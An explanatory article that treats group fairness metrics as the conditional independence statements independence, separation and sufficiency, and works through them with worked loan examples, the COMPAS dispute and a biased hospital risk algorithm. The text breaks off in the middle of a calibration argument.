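# Fairness metrics as conditional independence statements: how to write them, test them and judge what they say about justice

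## The three criteria and the probability behind them

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, treat social groups justly. Much of this work is measurement. An auditor groups people by race, sex or another characteristic and compares a statistic about the system's predictions across the groups, such as how often the system accepts people, how often it errs, or how often its favourable predictions come true. These comparisons are called group fairness metrics. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, many under several names.

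The usual way of organizing them comes from a textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. Barocas works on the ethics and policy of artificial intelligence at Microsoft Research and co-founded the ACM conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Hardt is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which describes the book as the first textbook dedicated to its subject. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University. According to *About the book*, it grew out of notes for the courses on fairness in machine learning that each of them taught in autumn 2017. They put draft chapters online for years before MIT Press published the printed edition in December 2023, and the full text is still free to read.

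In the third chapter, on classification, they argue that each of the dozens of metrics is either equivalent to or a relaxation of one of three statements about a prediction, a protected attribute and an outcome. Psychometricians used closely related criteria in the 1960s and 1970s to judge whether educational tests were fair to different groups of examinees. Cleary's criterion, the most influential of that period, requires that knowing a person's group should not help a linear model predict the outcome from the test score. In 1971, Darlington wrote four criteria as correlations between variables and gave a visual argument that they conflict in all but degenerate cases. Computer scientists rediscovered much of this decades later. The book supplied a common notation, and researchers still build on it. For example, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for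 Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, start from the same three criteria when they extend the metrics to decisions with more than two possible results.

### The variables

Suppose a lender is deciding on loan applications. Each applicant has a protected attribute, A, and an outcome, Y. A records membership in a group such as race or sex, and can take two or more values. Y is what the lender wants to know but cannot yet see. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and Y = 0 if they would default, so that 1 is the desirable outcome. Researchers who predict crime use the opposite coding, with Y = 1 for a defendant who reoffends. For them, a "false positive" is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend, whereas in the lending example it is a person who receives a loan and defaults. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

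The lender has other information about the applicant, such as income and credit history. A predictor turns that information into a number, the score R. The score with the smallest possible average squared error is the share of people with Y = 1 among everyone who has the same recorded features. A score doesn't have to be that accurate, or be learned from data. The body mass index, for example, is a score calculated by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres.

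The lender turns the score R into a decision by comparing it with a cutoff t. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 (accept) if R is above t and 0 (reject) otherwise. A doctor who treats everyone with a body mass index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is also using a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, the best cutoff for an accurate score is one half. In their study of credit scores, Barocas and colleagues assume that a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. An applicant who repays with probability p is then worth accepting only if p > 6 × (1 − p), which means p must exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

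The base rate of a group is the share of its members with Y = 1. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 who receive Ŷ = 1. In lending, this is the share who get the loan among applicants who would repay. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 who receive Ŷ = 1. Predictive values are calculated among people who received the same decision. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted applicants who repay, and the negative predictive value is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted.

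All of these are ratios of entries in the joint distribution, a table of how often each combination of A, R and Y occurs in the population. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision in place of the score, the table has eight entries. Barocas and colleagues call a criterion observational if we can check it from this table alone. Their three criteria are all observational, so checking them doesn't require looking inside the model or asking what the lender intended.

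### Independence, with and without a condition

Two variables U and V are independent, written U ⊥ V, if learning one tells you nothing about the other. This means that the probability P(U = u | V = v) is the same for every value v. U and V are conditionally independent given a third variable W, written U ⊥ V | W, if learning V tells you nothing more about U once you know W. In that case, for each value w, the probability P(U = u | V = v, W = w) is the same for every v.

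An invented example shows how much the two notions can differ. A researcher sorts 100 children and 100 adults into tall and short, and asks each whether they know the word "mortgage".

| | Tall, knows it | Tall, does not | Short, knows it | Short, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2 | 8 | 18 | 72 |
| Adults | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Everyone | 74 | 26 | 26 | 74 |

Overall, 74 of the 100 tall people know the word, but only 26 of the 100 short people do. Height and vocabulary are therefore dependent, and knowing one helps predict the other. Within an age group, it no longer helps. Among children, 2 of the 10 tall and 18 of the 90 short know the word, which is 20% in both cases. Among adults, 72 of the 90 tall and 8 of the 10 short know it, which is 80% in both cases, so vocabulary is independent of height given age.

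Two variables can also be independent overall but dependent once a third is known. The results of rolling two dice are independent, but if you know that their sum is even, a 3 on the first die means that the second is odd. Neither kind of independence implies the other, so an auditor who finds that scores have the same distribution in two groups cannot assume that this also holds among the people who repay.

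In U ⊥ V | W the order of U and V makes no difference. What matters is which variable stands after the bar.

### Three statements about scores, groups and outcomes

With three variables to arrange, Barocas and colleagues obtain their criteria by changing what stands where.

Independence is the statement R ⊥ A. As a question: are scores alike across groups? For a decision it becomes an equality of acceptance rates,

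P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

for every pair of groups a and b, and in that form it is best known as demographic parity. The outcome Y does not occur in the formula. An auditor can therefore check independence without knowing who would have repaid, and for the same reason the formula takes no account of it. If scores satisfy independence, so does every decision that applies one cutoff to all groups. A lender with a separate cutoff for each group may lose the property.

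The criterion called separation puts the outcome after the bar: R ⊥ A | Y. Are scores alike among people with the same outcome? For decisions this amounts to two equalities,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b) and

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b),

the first for true positive rates and the second for false positive rates. Hence its other names, equalized odds and error rate parity. The thought behind it is that Y sorts applicants into classes with an equal claim to acceptance. A lender may then accept more people from one group if that group contains more people who repay, but must treat repayers alike wherever they come from, and defaulters too.

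For sufficiency, the score and the outcome trade places: Y ⊥ A | R. Are outcomes alike among people with the same score? The formula is

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

for every score value r that occurs. The score is "sufficient" because it already contains whatever group membership could add to the prediction. Calibration by group is the same requirement with the scores labelled as true frequencies. With Ŷ in place of R, sufficiency means that positive and negative predictive values are equal across groups.

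A score R can satisfy sufficiency even when the decision Ŷ based on it does not. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people scored 0.6 repay, as do 90% of those scored 0.9. A lender with a cutoff of 0.5 accepts them all. If most of those accepted from group a scored 0.9 and most of those from group b scored 0.6, the accepted members of group a will repay more often, so the decision violates sufficiency. Anyone who reports the result of a sufficiency test therefore has to say whether it concerns R or Ŷ.

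Separation and sufficiency are easy to confuse, since both involve all three variables and both sound like demands for equal accuracy. Separation takes applicants with the same outcome and compares the lender's decisions across groups, while sufficiency takes applicants with the same assessment and compares their outcomes across groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants, arose largely because the critics looked at error rates and the developer looked at whether a given score meant the same risk in each group.

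### One lender, two groups

Let each of two groups contain 1,000 applicants. In group a, 600 of them would repay; in group b, 300 would. The base rates are thus 60% and 30%. In both groups the lender accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. (A real lender never finds out what the people it rejected would have done. Here the full table is given.)

| | Repayers accepted | Repayers rejected | Defaulters accepted | Defaulters rejected |
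|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 480 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Group b | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |

These eight counts, each divided by 2,000, are the joint distribution, and every rate can be computed from them. The lender accepts 480 + 80 = 560 people from group a, of whom 480 repay, so the positive predictive value is 85.7%. It accepts 240 + 140 = 380 people from group b, of whom 240 repay, so the value is 63.2%. Of the 440 people rejected from group a, 320 would have defaulted (72.7%), as would 560 of the 620 rejected from group b (90.3%).

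| | Group a | Group b | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 56% | 38% | Independence |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Separation |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | Separation |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 63.2% | Sufficiency |
| Negative predictive value | 72.7% | 90.3% | Sufficiency |

Separation holds exactly. Independence and sufficiency both fail, and by wide margins.

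A lender can make mistakes at the same rate in both groups and still accept borrowers who repay at very different rates, because the groups' repayment rates differed before the decision. Odds make the arithmetic clearest. Before any decision, the odds that a member repays are 600 to 400, or 1.5, in group a and 300 to 700 in group b. In both groups, a repayer is four times as likely to be accepted as a defaulter (80% against 20%), so acceptance is equally strong evidence of repayment and multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise to 6 to 1 in group a, which is a repayment probability of 85.7%, and to 12 to 7 in group b, which is 63.2%.

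The difference would show in the lender's accounts. If each repaid loan earns 1 and each default costs 6, as in the book's credit study, the loans to group a earn 480 and lose 480, so they break even. The loans to group b earn 240 and lose 840. In the same data, an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group, but group b as a whole receives about two thirds as many loans as group a.

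### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Leaving A out of the data guarantees none of the three criteria. The hope that doing so makes a predictor impartial is called fairness through unawareness. A lender confronted with such a table might appeal to it by replying that its model has never seen anyone's race or sex.

The main reason is that other features contain the same information. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds that can be combined. If two equally large groups differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation in their averages on each of many unrelated, normally distributed features, someone guessing a person's group from one feature will be right about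 54% of the time. With 100 features the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is nearly 98%. A learning algorithm that loses column A can therefore rebuild it from the remaining columns whenever doing so improves its predictions, and may arrive at practically the same predictor as before. Sometimes a single detailed source is enough, as when classifiers tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina.

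In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models on five tabular datasets and two sets of chest X-rays, without the protected attribute A among the inputs. On Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting income, separate classifiers could still recover group membership from the ordinary model's internal representation far better than chance. That model also violated all three criteria. The share of people with a favourable prediction differed between the groups by 40 percentage points, the measure of unequal error rates was 0.28, and positive predictive values differed by 18 percentage points.

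A stronger measure is to remove all information that reveals group membership. If the information a predictor uses is independent of A, its scores must be too, so this measure secures independence. But it can conflict with the other two criteria. If the lender in the earlier example, with 2,000 applicants, accepts 470 from each group, the total number of loans stays the same. Group a then has too few loans for the 600 people who would repay, while group b has more loans than repayers, so at least 170 must go to people who default. Parikh and colleagues observed the same pattern when they forced the Adult model to discard group information. The gap in favourable predictions shrank from 40 points to 4, but the measure of unequal error rates rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and the gap in positive predictive values rose from 18 points to 49. The gap in negative predictive values hardly changed. The model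 also became worse at ranking people by income.

Ignoring the group attribute can also violate sufficiency, because a predictor can give scores the same meaning in each group only if it can detect and adjust for differences between the groups. As an extreme case, suppose the lender knows only that 900 of its 2,000 applicants would repay, and scores everyone 0.45. This violates sufficiency because 60% of applicants in group a repay, compared with 30% in group b. Ignoring the attribute can also harm the people it was meant to protect. Barocas and colleagues give the example of medication, where the right choice can depend on race if race correlates with the underlying causes of a condition.

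American lenders, which have been subject to anti-discrimination law for some fifty years, do more than delete protected traits from their models' inputs. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, found that lenders first screen the inputs for both protected traits and close proxies. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables and bar the red ones. Lenders then test the models that matter most to consumers for disparities in their results. Several interviewees described ratios that compare how favourably a model treats each group, whereas a lawyer at one institution described checking predicted default rates against each group's historical rate. The first practice is close to independence and the second to calibration, and a model could easily pass one and fail the other. Another lawyer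 complained that regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on which to use.

All three formulas include A, so such tests also need information that the model must not have. A lender with no record of its applicants' race cannot check any of the three criteria. Many lenders are wary of asking applicants their race, and estimate it from surnames and addresses for the audit.

The eight counts in the loan example are enough to determine which formulas hold. They don't show whether the lender has wronged anyone, why 600 people in one group would repay and only 300 in the other, or whether the rejected members of group b have a complaint against the lender or against somebody else. Barocas and colleagues write of their own definitions in the preface, "None is sufficient to support conclusive claims of fairness." In their fourth chapter, they try to connect the criteria with moral ideas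 about discrimination and equal opportunity. De Pin (2026), reviewing the book for *The Reasoner*, judges that the connection remains loose, because moral claims depend on how a disparity came about, which the statistics don't record. An auditor who can state and test the three criteria still has to explain what the results have to do with justice.

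## Choosing the group, the outcome and the population

To test a criterion such as R ⊥ A | Y, an auditor must decide who belongs to which group, what counts as the outcome, whether R is a score or a decision, and whose records to include. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail, even though the formula stays the same.

### The group

Whether independence holds can depend on how finely an auditor divides the population. Suppose a lender accepts half the applicants from group a, and group b consists of two equally large communities with acceptance rates of 70% and 30%. Independence holds when the auditor compares a with b, since both have a rate of 50%, but fails by a wide margin when the auditor treats the two communities as separate groups. Barocas and colleagues warn that a classification can itself do harm if it is too coarse, too fine, misleading or inaccurate.

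The chapter *Relative notions of fairness* discusses which characteristics deserve attention. An employer who rejects left-handed applicants acts arbitrarily, but those applicants can find work elsewhere. If handedness limited people's chances in jobs, housing and credit, as race and gender have done, it would be a characteristic of special concern.

Somebody also has to record each person's group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of an algorithm that selects patients for extra care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) relied on what patients had told the hospital. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, set aside the others who named a race other than White, and treated the rest as White. They acknowledge that this left them unable to study people with intersecting racial and ethnic identities.

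Such records can be wrong or incomplete, as *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out for hospitals, and so can the estimates that lenders make from surnames and addresses. Suppose that the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group uses an estimate that is wrong for a random fifth of each. The true acceptance rates are 56% and 38%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Each estimated group contains members of both true groups, so the measured rates are 52.4% and 41.6%, a gap of only 10.8 points. The gap in positive predictive values shrinks from 23 points to 13. An auditor who tolerates gaps of up to 15 points would pass this lender on both measures, but would fail it on both with correct labels. Errors that aren't random can also exaggerate a gap. If the estimate tends to place the more prosperous members of group b in group a, it removes from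 b the people most likely to get a loan.

A score that passes a fairness test by race and another by sex can still fail for combinations of the two, as Stewart (2022) shows in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*. His example has seven people, whom we can think of as loan applicants.

| | Score 2/3, repays | Score 2/3, defaults | Score 0, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 1 | 1 | 0 |
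| Black women | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White women | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three men have a score of 2/3, and two of them repay. The same is true of the women, the Black applicants and the White applicants. The one person with a score of 0 defaults. The score is therefore calibrated by sex and by race, but not by the two combined. Among applicants with a score of 2/3, the one Black woman and the one White man repay, but only one of the two Black men and one of the two White women do. Multiplying every entry by 1,000 would not change these proportions. Stewart constructs a similar example for error rates.

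A criterion that holds for every combination of race and sex also holds for race alone and for sex alone, because the rate in a broad group is an average of equal rates. This is a reason to test narrow groups, but somebody has to choose which groupings count, because an imperfect classifier always fails for some group, if only the group of people it misclassified. Stewart proves that a score calibrated for every possible grouping must give 1 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Allowing some tolerance helps little, because a score that stays within 5 percentage points of calibration for every grouping must also be within 5 points of each person's actual outcome.

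In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. A US court allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, but not one on behalf of Black women in particular. It saw no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed the case when she introduced the term "intersectionality". An auditor who gives A a separate value for Black women could detect such a pattern of layoffs. But Barocas and colleagues caution that this formal step doesn't capture the distinctive disadvantages that people who belong to several protected groups may experience.

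### The outcome

Datasets often record an outcome Y that is easier to measure than the one the decision maker wants to know. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data show whether the police made another arrest. Many crimes go unobserved, and the police choose where to patrol and whom to arrest. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call systematic errors of this kind label bias. They cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people delivering drugs.

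Suppose a tool gives the same high score to 100 defendants from each of two groups, and the police later rearrest 30 from each, so the score implies the same chance of rearrest in both groups. If the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and three quarters in the second, then 60 people reoffended in the first group and 40 in the second. At this score, sufficiency holds when the outcome is rearrest but not when it is reoffending, and the court's records would not reveal the difference.

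Obermeyer and colleagues had data on both the stand-in, medical costs, and something close to what it stood for, patients' health. They studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients for high-risk care management, a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

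| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score comes close to satisfying sufficiency when Y is cost but clearly fails when Y is illness. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The results for cost and illness differ because Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including difficulties with transport and child care, distrust of the health care system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of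 cost understates how ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

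People usually describe cost in this case as a badly chosen proxy. Barocas and colleagues suggest that the health system may instead have wanted to reduce its spending. If so, cost was the right outcome for that purpose, and the objection should be to the purpose itself.

Later researchers have used the case to test remedies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the original team's released data, which are partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy, to study what to do when cost is the only outcome available for training. A model given only current health found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a model that also had past spending and demographic data. It also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* described a tool, AEquity, that could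 identify the least biased of the available outcomes using a sample of 1,024 patients. According to a 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the original team later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. The review also notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. But predicting cost was common practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

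### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In the first, the outcome exists for everyone but can remain hidden, as with a disease in a patient whom no doctor has tested. In the second, the outcome occurs only if the person is accepted. Someone who gets no loan neither repays nor defaults, so a claim about that person's Y is a claim about what would have happened if they had received the loan.

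An auditor can still test independence, which doesn't involve Y, and compare positive predictive values, which concern only the people the lender accepted. Separation is much harder to test. In the loan example, the bank knows that 480 of its 560 borrowers in group a repaid, and 240 of its 380 in group b. It doesn't know how many of the 620 people it rejected from group b would have repaid. If none would have, the true positive rate in group b is 100%. If all would have, it is 28%. For group a the possible range is 52% to 100%. The bank's records are therefore compatible with equal true positive rates and with a gap of 72 points. Testing separation on only the accepted applicants would always produce a pass, whether or not it holds for all applicants, because the true and false positive rates are then both 100% in every group.

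The same problem arises when a bank tests a new model on its old borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a model is across all applicants. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), they may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes with another model, but the result of the fairness test then depends on whether that model is equally reliable for each group. Another is to make assumptions about how past decision makers chose whom to accept, and to report the range of results compatible with those assumptions.

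A decision can also change the predicted outcome. A college that predicts a student will drop out may offer tutoring, and the student may stay as a result. The useful warning then appears in the data as an error. Obermeyer and colleagues had to run several checks to rule out that the care programme had greatly improved the health measures they used to judge the scores.

### The outcome as a measure of merit

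Even a perfectly recorded outcome may be the wrong one to use. Separation gives people with the same Y an equal claim to acceptance, so choosing Y is a moral decision about what that claim should depend on.

*Relative notions of fairness* describes merit as whatever qualities help an institution reach its goals, and these goals vary. An employer looking for cheap labour could set Y = 1 for applicants who would accept a low salary. It would satisfy separation if it treated all such applicants alike and all others alike. Another employer might want people who will stay for years without taking leave. Many women who plan to have children would then have Y = 0, even if they are as able as other applicants and have prepared just as hard. The chapter contrasts merit with desert, which depends on what people have done to earn an opportunity. By that standard, these women deserve the same assessment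 as anyone else with their skills. An employer who rejects them could satisfy separation when Y is uninterrupted service but violate it when Y is ability to do the job.

Critics have argued against separation on the grounds that the outcome may be inadequate. Barocas and colleagues accept the concern but reply that it applies equally to all supervised learning, which trains models on examples with known outcomes. A hospital that predicts the wrong outcome will select the wrong patients whether or not anyone compares error rates. Barocas and colleagues write that it may be right to suspend the use of such methods if people can't agree on an adequate outcome.

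The reply is right that the fault lies in the choice of outcome, and the hospital algorithm shows that sufficiency is just as vulnerable. But the reply offers little help to an institution that presents equal error rates as evidence of fairness. Developers and auditors often take Y from the same column of the same dataset, so the audit can't expose a mistake in that column. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem because they had medical records to compare with the costs. Independence avoids this difficulty, but only by ignoring real differences in illness or ability to repay along with the false ones.

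### The score and the decision

Researchers often apply the same formula to a score and to a decision, and speak of a "fair prediction". Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, consider this misleading because a prediction affects people only when somebody acts on it. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole system that produces decisions. A COMPAS score doesn't discriminate against a defendant until a judge uses it. Decision makers also usually consider more than the prediction. A bank may consider the interest rate and its business strategy as well as the chance of repayment.

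Two courts could use the same scoring tool on similar defendants. In the first, the judge detains everyone above a certain score. In the second, the judge uses the same cutoff but often makes exceptions for members of one group. An auditor who tests the scores will get the same result in both courts, but an auditor who tests the decisions may find equal detention rates in the first court and very unequal rates in the second.

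Scantamburlo and colleagues divide responsibility between two roles, which often belong to different departments or companies. The "prediction-modeler" has to supply a meaningful and robust prediction, along with the information others need to use it fairly. The "decision-maker" is responsible for the decisions and their consequences. A modeler can guarantee fair decisions in advance only if the decision-maker follows a fixed rule. Otherwise, any correction has to be made when the decisions are made.

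The hospital study shows how much can depend on the modeler even when people make the final choice. Doctors had discretion over enrolment and received information from the patients' records. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. The hospital was responsible for whom it enrolled, but its doctors would have done better with a prediction of illness as well as the prediction of cost.

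### The population

Independence, separation and sufficiency compare rates within groups, so they don't depend on how many people are in each group. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that if a random half of one group decides not to apply, a classifier that satisfied one of these criteria will still satisfy it. Yet few people would call a bank fair if it discouraged that group from applying.

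In the loan example, suppose a random half of group b does not apply. The bank makes 190 loans to the group instead of 380, and 120 people who would have borrowed and repaid get no loan. The table shows the rates for group b before and after this change, and then recalculated with all 1,000 potential applicants in the denominator.

| Group b | Everyone applies | Half apply, rates among applicants | Half apply, rates among all 1,000 |
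|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 380 | 190 | 190 |
| Acceptance rate | 38% | 38% | 19% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The true and false positive rates in group a are 80% and 20%. The bank therefore satisfies separation among applicants but violates it among everyone who might have applied.

If the people who stay away are not a random selection, the rates among applicants change as well, and a bank could exploit this. Suppose it discourages applications from 321 of the 620 people in group b whom it would have rejected. The group's acceptance rate rises from 38% to 56%, the same as in group a, so independence holds even though the bank makes no additional loans. If the 321 are typical of the 620, the group's true positive rate rises to 89% and its false positive rate to 34%, so the bank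 no longer satisfies separation.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes five mistakes that researchers make when they separate a technical system from its social context. One is the framing trap, in which researchers model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. An auditor who looks only at applications falls into it if the unfairness lies in the bank's advertising, its branch locations or how its staff treat people who ask about a loan. Similarly, the hospital study included only insured patients, so its rates leave out people without insurance, however ill they were.

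Including people who didn't apply requires information that banks rarely have. The last column of the table counts all of them as rejected, but some may have preferred a competitor or not wanted to borrow. To decide whom to include, the auditor needs to know who would have applied if the bank had welcomed them, and application records don't contain that information.

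## Translating named fairness metrics into the three statements

An auditor who has settled on the groups, the outcome and the population still has to choose among dozens of metrics whose names don't reliably indicate their formulas. "Group fairness" usually means equal acceptance rates, although every metric of this kind compares groups. Barocas and colleagues list "avoiding disparate mistreatment" as another name for separation. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers who coined the phrase also used it for equal predictive values and equal accuracy.

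An auditor can usually find the statement behind a metric by identifying what is being compared and among which people. The variable being compared goes before the bar, and the variable that defines those people goes after it. If the metric is a rate, those people are the ones counted in its denominator.

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute relied on different fairness statements. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk label. ProPublica compared labels among people with the same outcome, so its statement is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 0, which is half of separation. The developer, Northpointe, replied that among defendants with a higher-risk label, about the same share of each race were rearrested. Northpointe compared outcomes among people with the same label, so its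 statement is Y ⊥ A | Ŷ = 1, which is half of sufficiency.

### The common metrics

For demographic parity, the auditor compares acceptance rates among everyone, so the statement is Ŷ ⊥ A, with no conditioning variable. One rate per group is enough because a decision has only two values, so equal acceptance rates mean equal rejection rates. For a score, equal averages would not be enough, because everyone in one group could score 0.5 while half of the other group scored 0 and half scored 1.

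For equalized odds, the auditor compares true and false positive rates. These are acceptance rates among people with the same outcome, so the statement is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Some audits report the false negative rate instead of the true positive rate, but the two add up to 100%, so the statement doesn't change.

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates across groups, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 1. It is a relaxation of separation, so it follows from separation but does not guarantee it. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example of an employer who considers 3 women and 97 men. The employer accepts one of the two suitable women and one of the two suitable men, so equal opportunity holds. But the employer also rejects the only unsuitable woman and accepts 94 of the 95 unsuitable men, a disparity that equal opportunity does not measure.

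Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ = 1. It relaxes sufficiency, which for decisions also requires equal negative predictive values.

An audit that reports only relaxations can make a system look fairer than it is. In another of Makhlouf and colleagues' examples, with five women and seven men, the false positive rate is 50% for both sexes and the negative predictive value is 33% for both. But the employer accepts 60% of the suitable men and only 33% of the suitable women, so separation fails. The positive predictive value is 75% for men and 50% for women, so sufficiency fails too.

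| Metric | What the auditor compares | Among whom | Relation to the three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, statistical parity | Decisions | Everyone | Equivalent to independence |
| Equalized odds, error rate balance | Decisions | People with the same outcome | Equivalent to separation |
| Equal opportunity | Decisions | People with Y = 1 | Relaxes separation |
| Predictive equality | Decisions | People with Y = 0 | Relaxes separation |
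| Balance for the positive class | Average scores | People with Y = 1 | Relaxes separation |
| Balance for the negative class | Average scores | People with Y = 0 | Relaxes separation |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Outcomes | People with the same decision | Equivalent to sufficiency |
| Predictive parity | Outcomes | People with Ŷ = 1 | Relaxes sufficiency |
| Calibration by group | Outcomes | People with the same score | Equivalent to sufficiency after relabelling |
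| Conditional statistical parity | Decisions | People who share a chosen feature | None of the three in general |

The equivalences for decisions concern Ŷ only. A lender whose decisions satisfy equalized odds at one cutoff may violate it at another.

### When the variables trade places

The most common mistake is to swap the variable to compare and the variable to hold fixed. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by the number predicted to have it. The denominator should be the number of people who lack the trait. The entry's fraction is the false discovery rate, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value and therefore belongs with sufficiency.

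The lender with 1,000 applicants in each group has a false positive rate of 20% in both. The encyclopedia's definition, which divides the accepted defaulters by everyone accepted, instead gives 80/560, or 14%, in group a and 140/380, or 37%, in group b. An auditor who used that definition would wrongly conclude that the lender violates equalized odds.

Equalized odds compares people who had the same outcome, and people who were equally likely to reoffend can have different outcomes. It therefore doesn't guarantee that equally likely reoffenders get the same score, although the same entry also suggests that it does. Suppose a credit score gives each person's true probability of repaying, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. Half of group a and a fifth of group b score 0.8, and the lender accepts only them. The lender treats equally likely repayers alike in both groups but violates equalized odds, because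 it accepts 80% of the people who would repay in group a and 50% in group b.

Specialists make similar slips. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) at one point labels a criterion about error rates "sufficiency", though its own table correctly matches that criterion with separation. In their credit study, Barocas and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of good borrowers whom the lender predicts will default. With repayment as the positive outcome, that is the false negative rate. Their graph shows the right quantity, the share of defaulters who get a loan. Writing out each fraction in words is safer than relying on its name.

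### From sufficiency to calibration and back

A score is calibrated by group if P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and every group a. This implies sufficiency because the right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so people with the same score have Y = 1 equally often in every group.

A score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated, for example if it consists of letter grades. Barocas and colleagues prove that relabeling the score values is enough to calibrate it. Let ℓ(r) be the share of people with Y = 1 among those with score r. Under sufficiency this share is the same in every group, so one function ℓ works for all groups. Replacing each person's score R with S = ℓ(R) therefore gives a score that is calibrated in every group.

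Take the members of group a whose new score is s. They may have had several different old scores, but at each of those scores a share s of them have Y = 1. The share among all of them is a weighted average:

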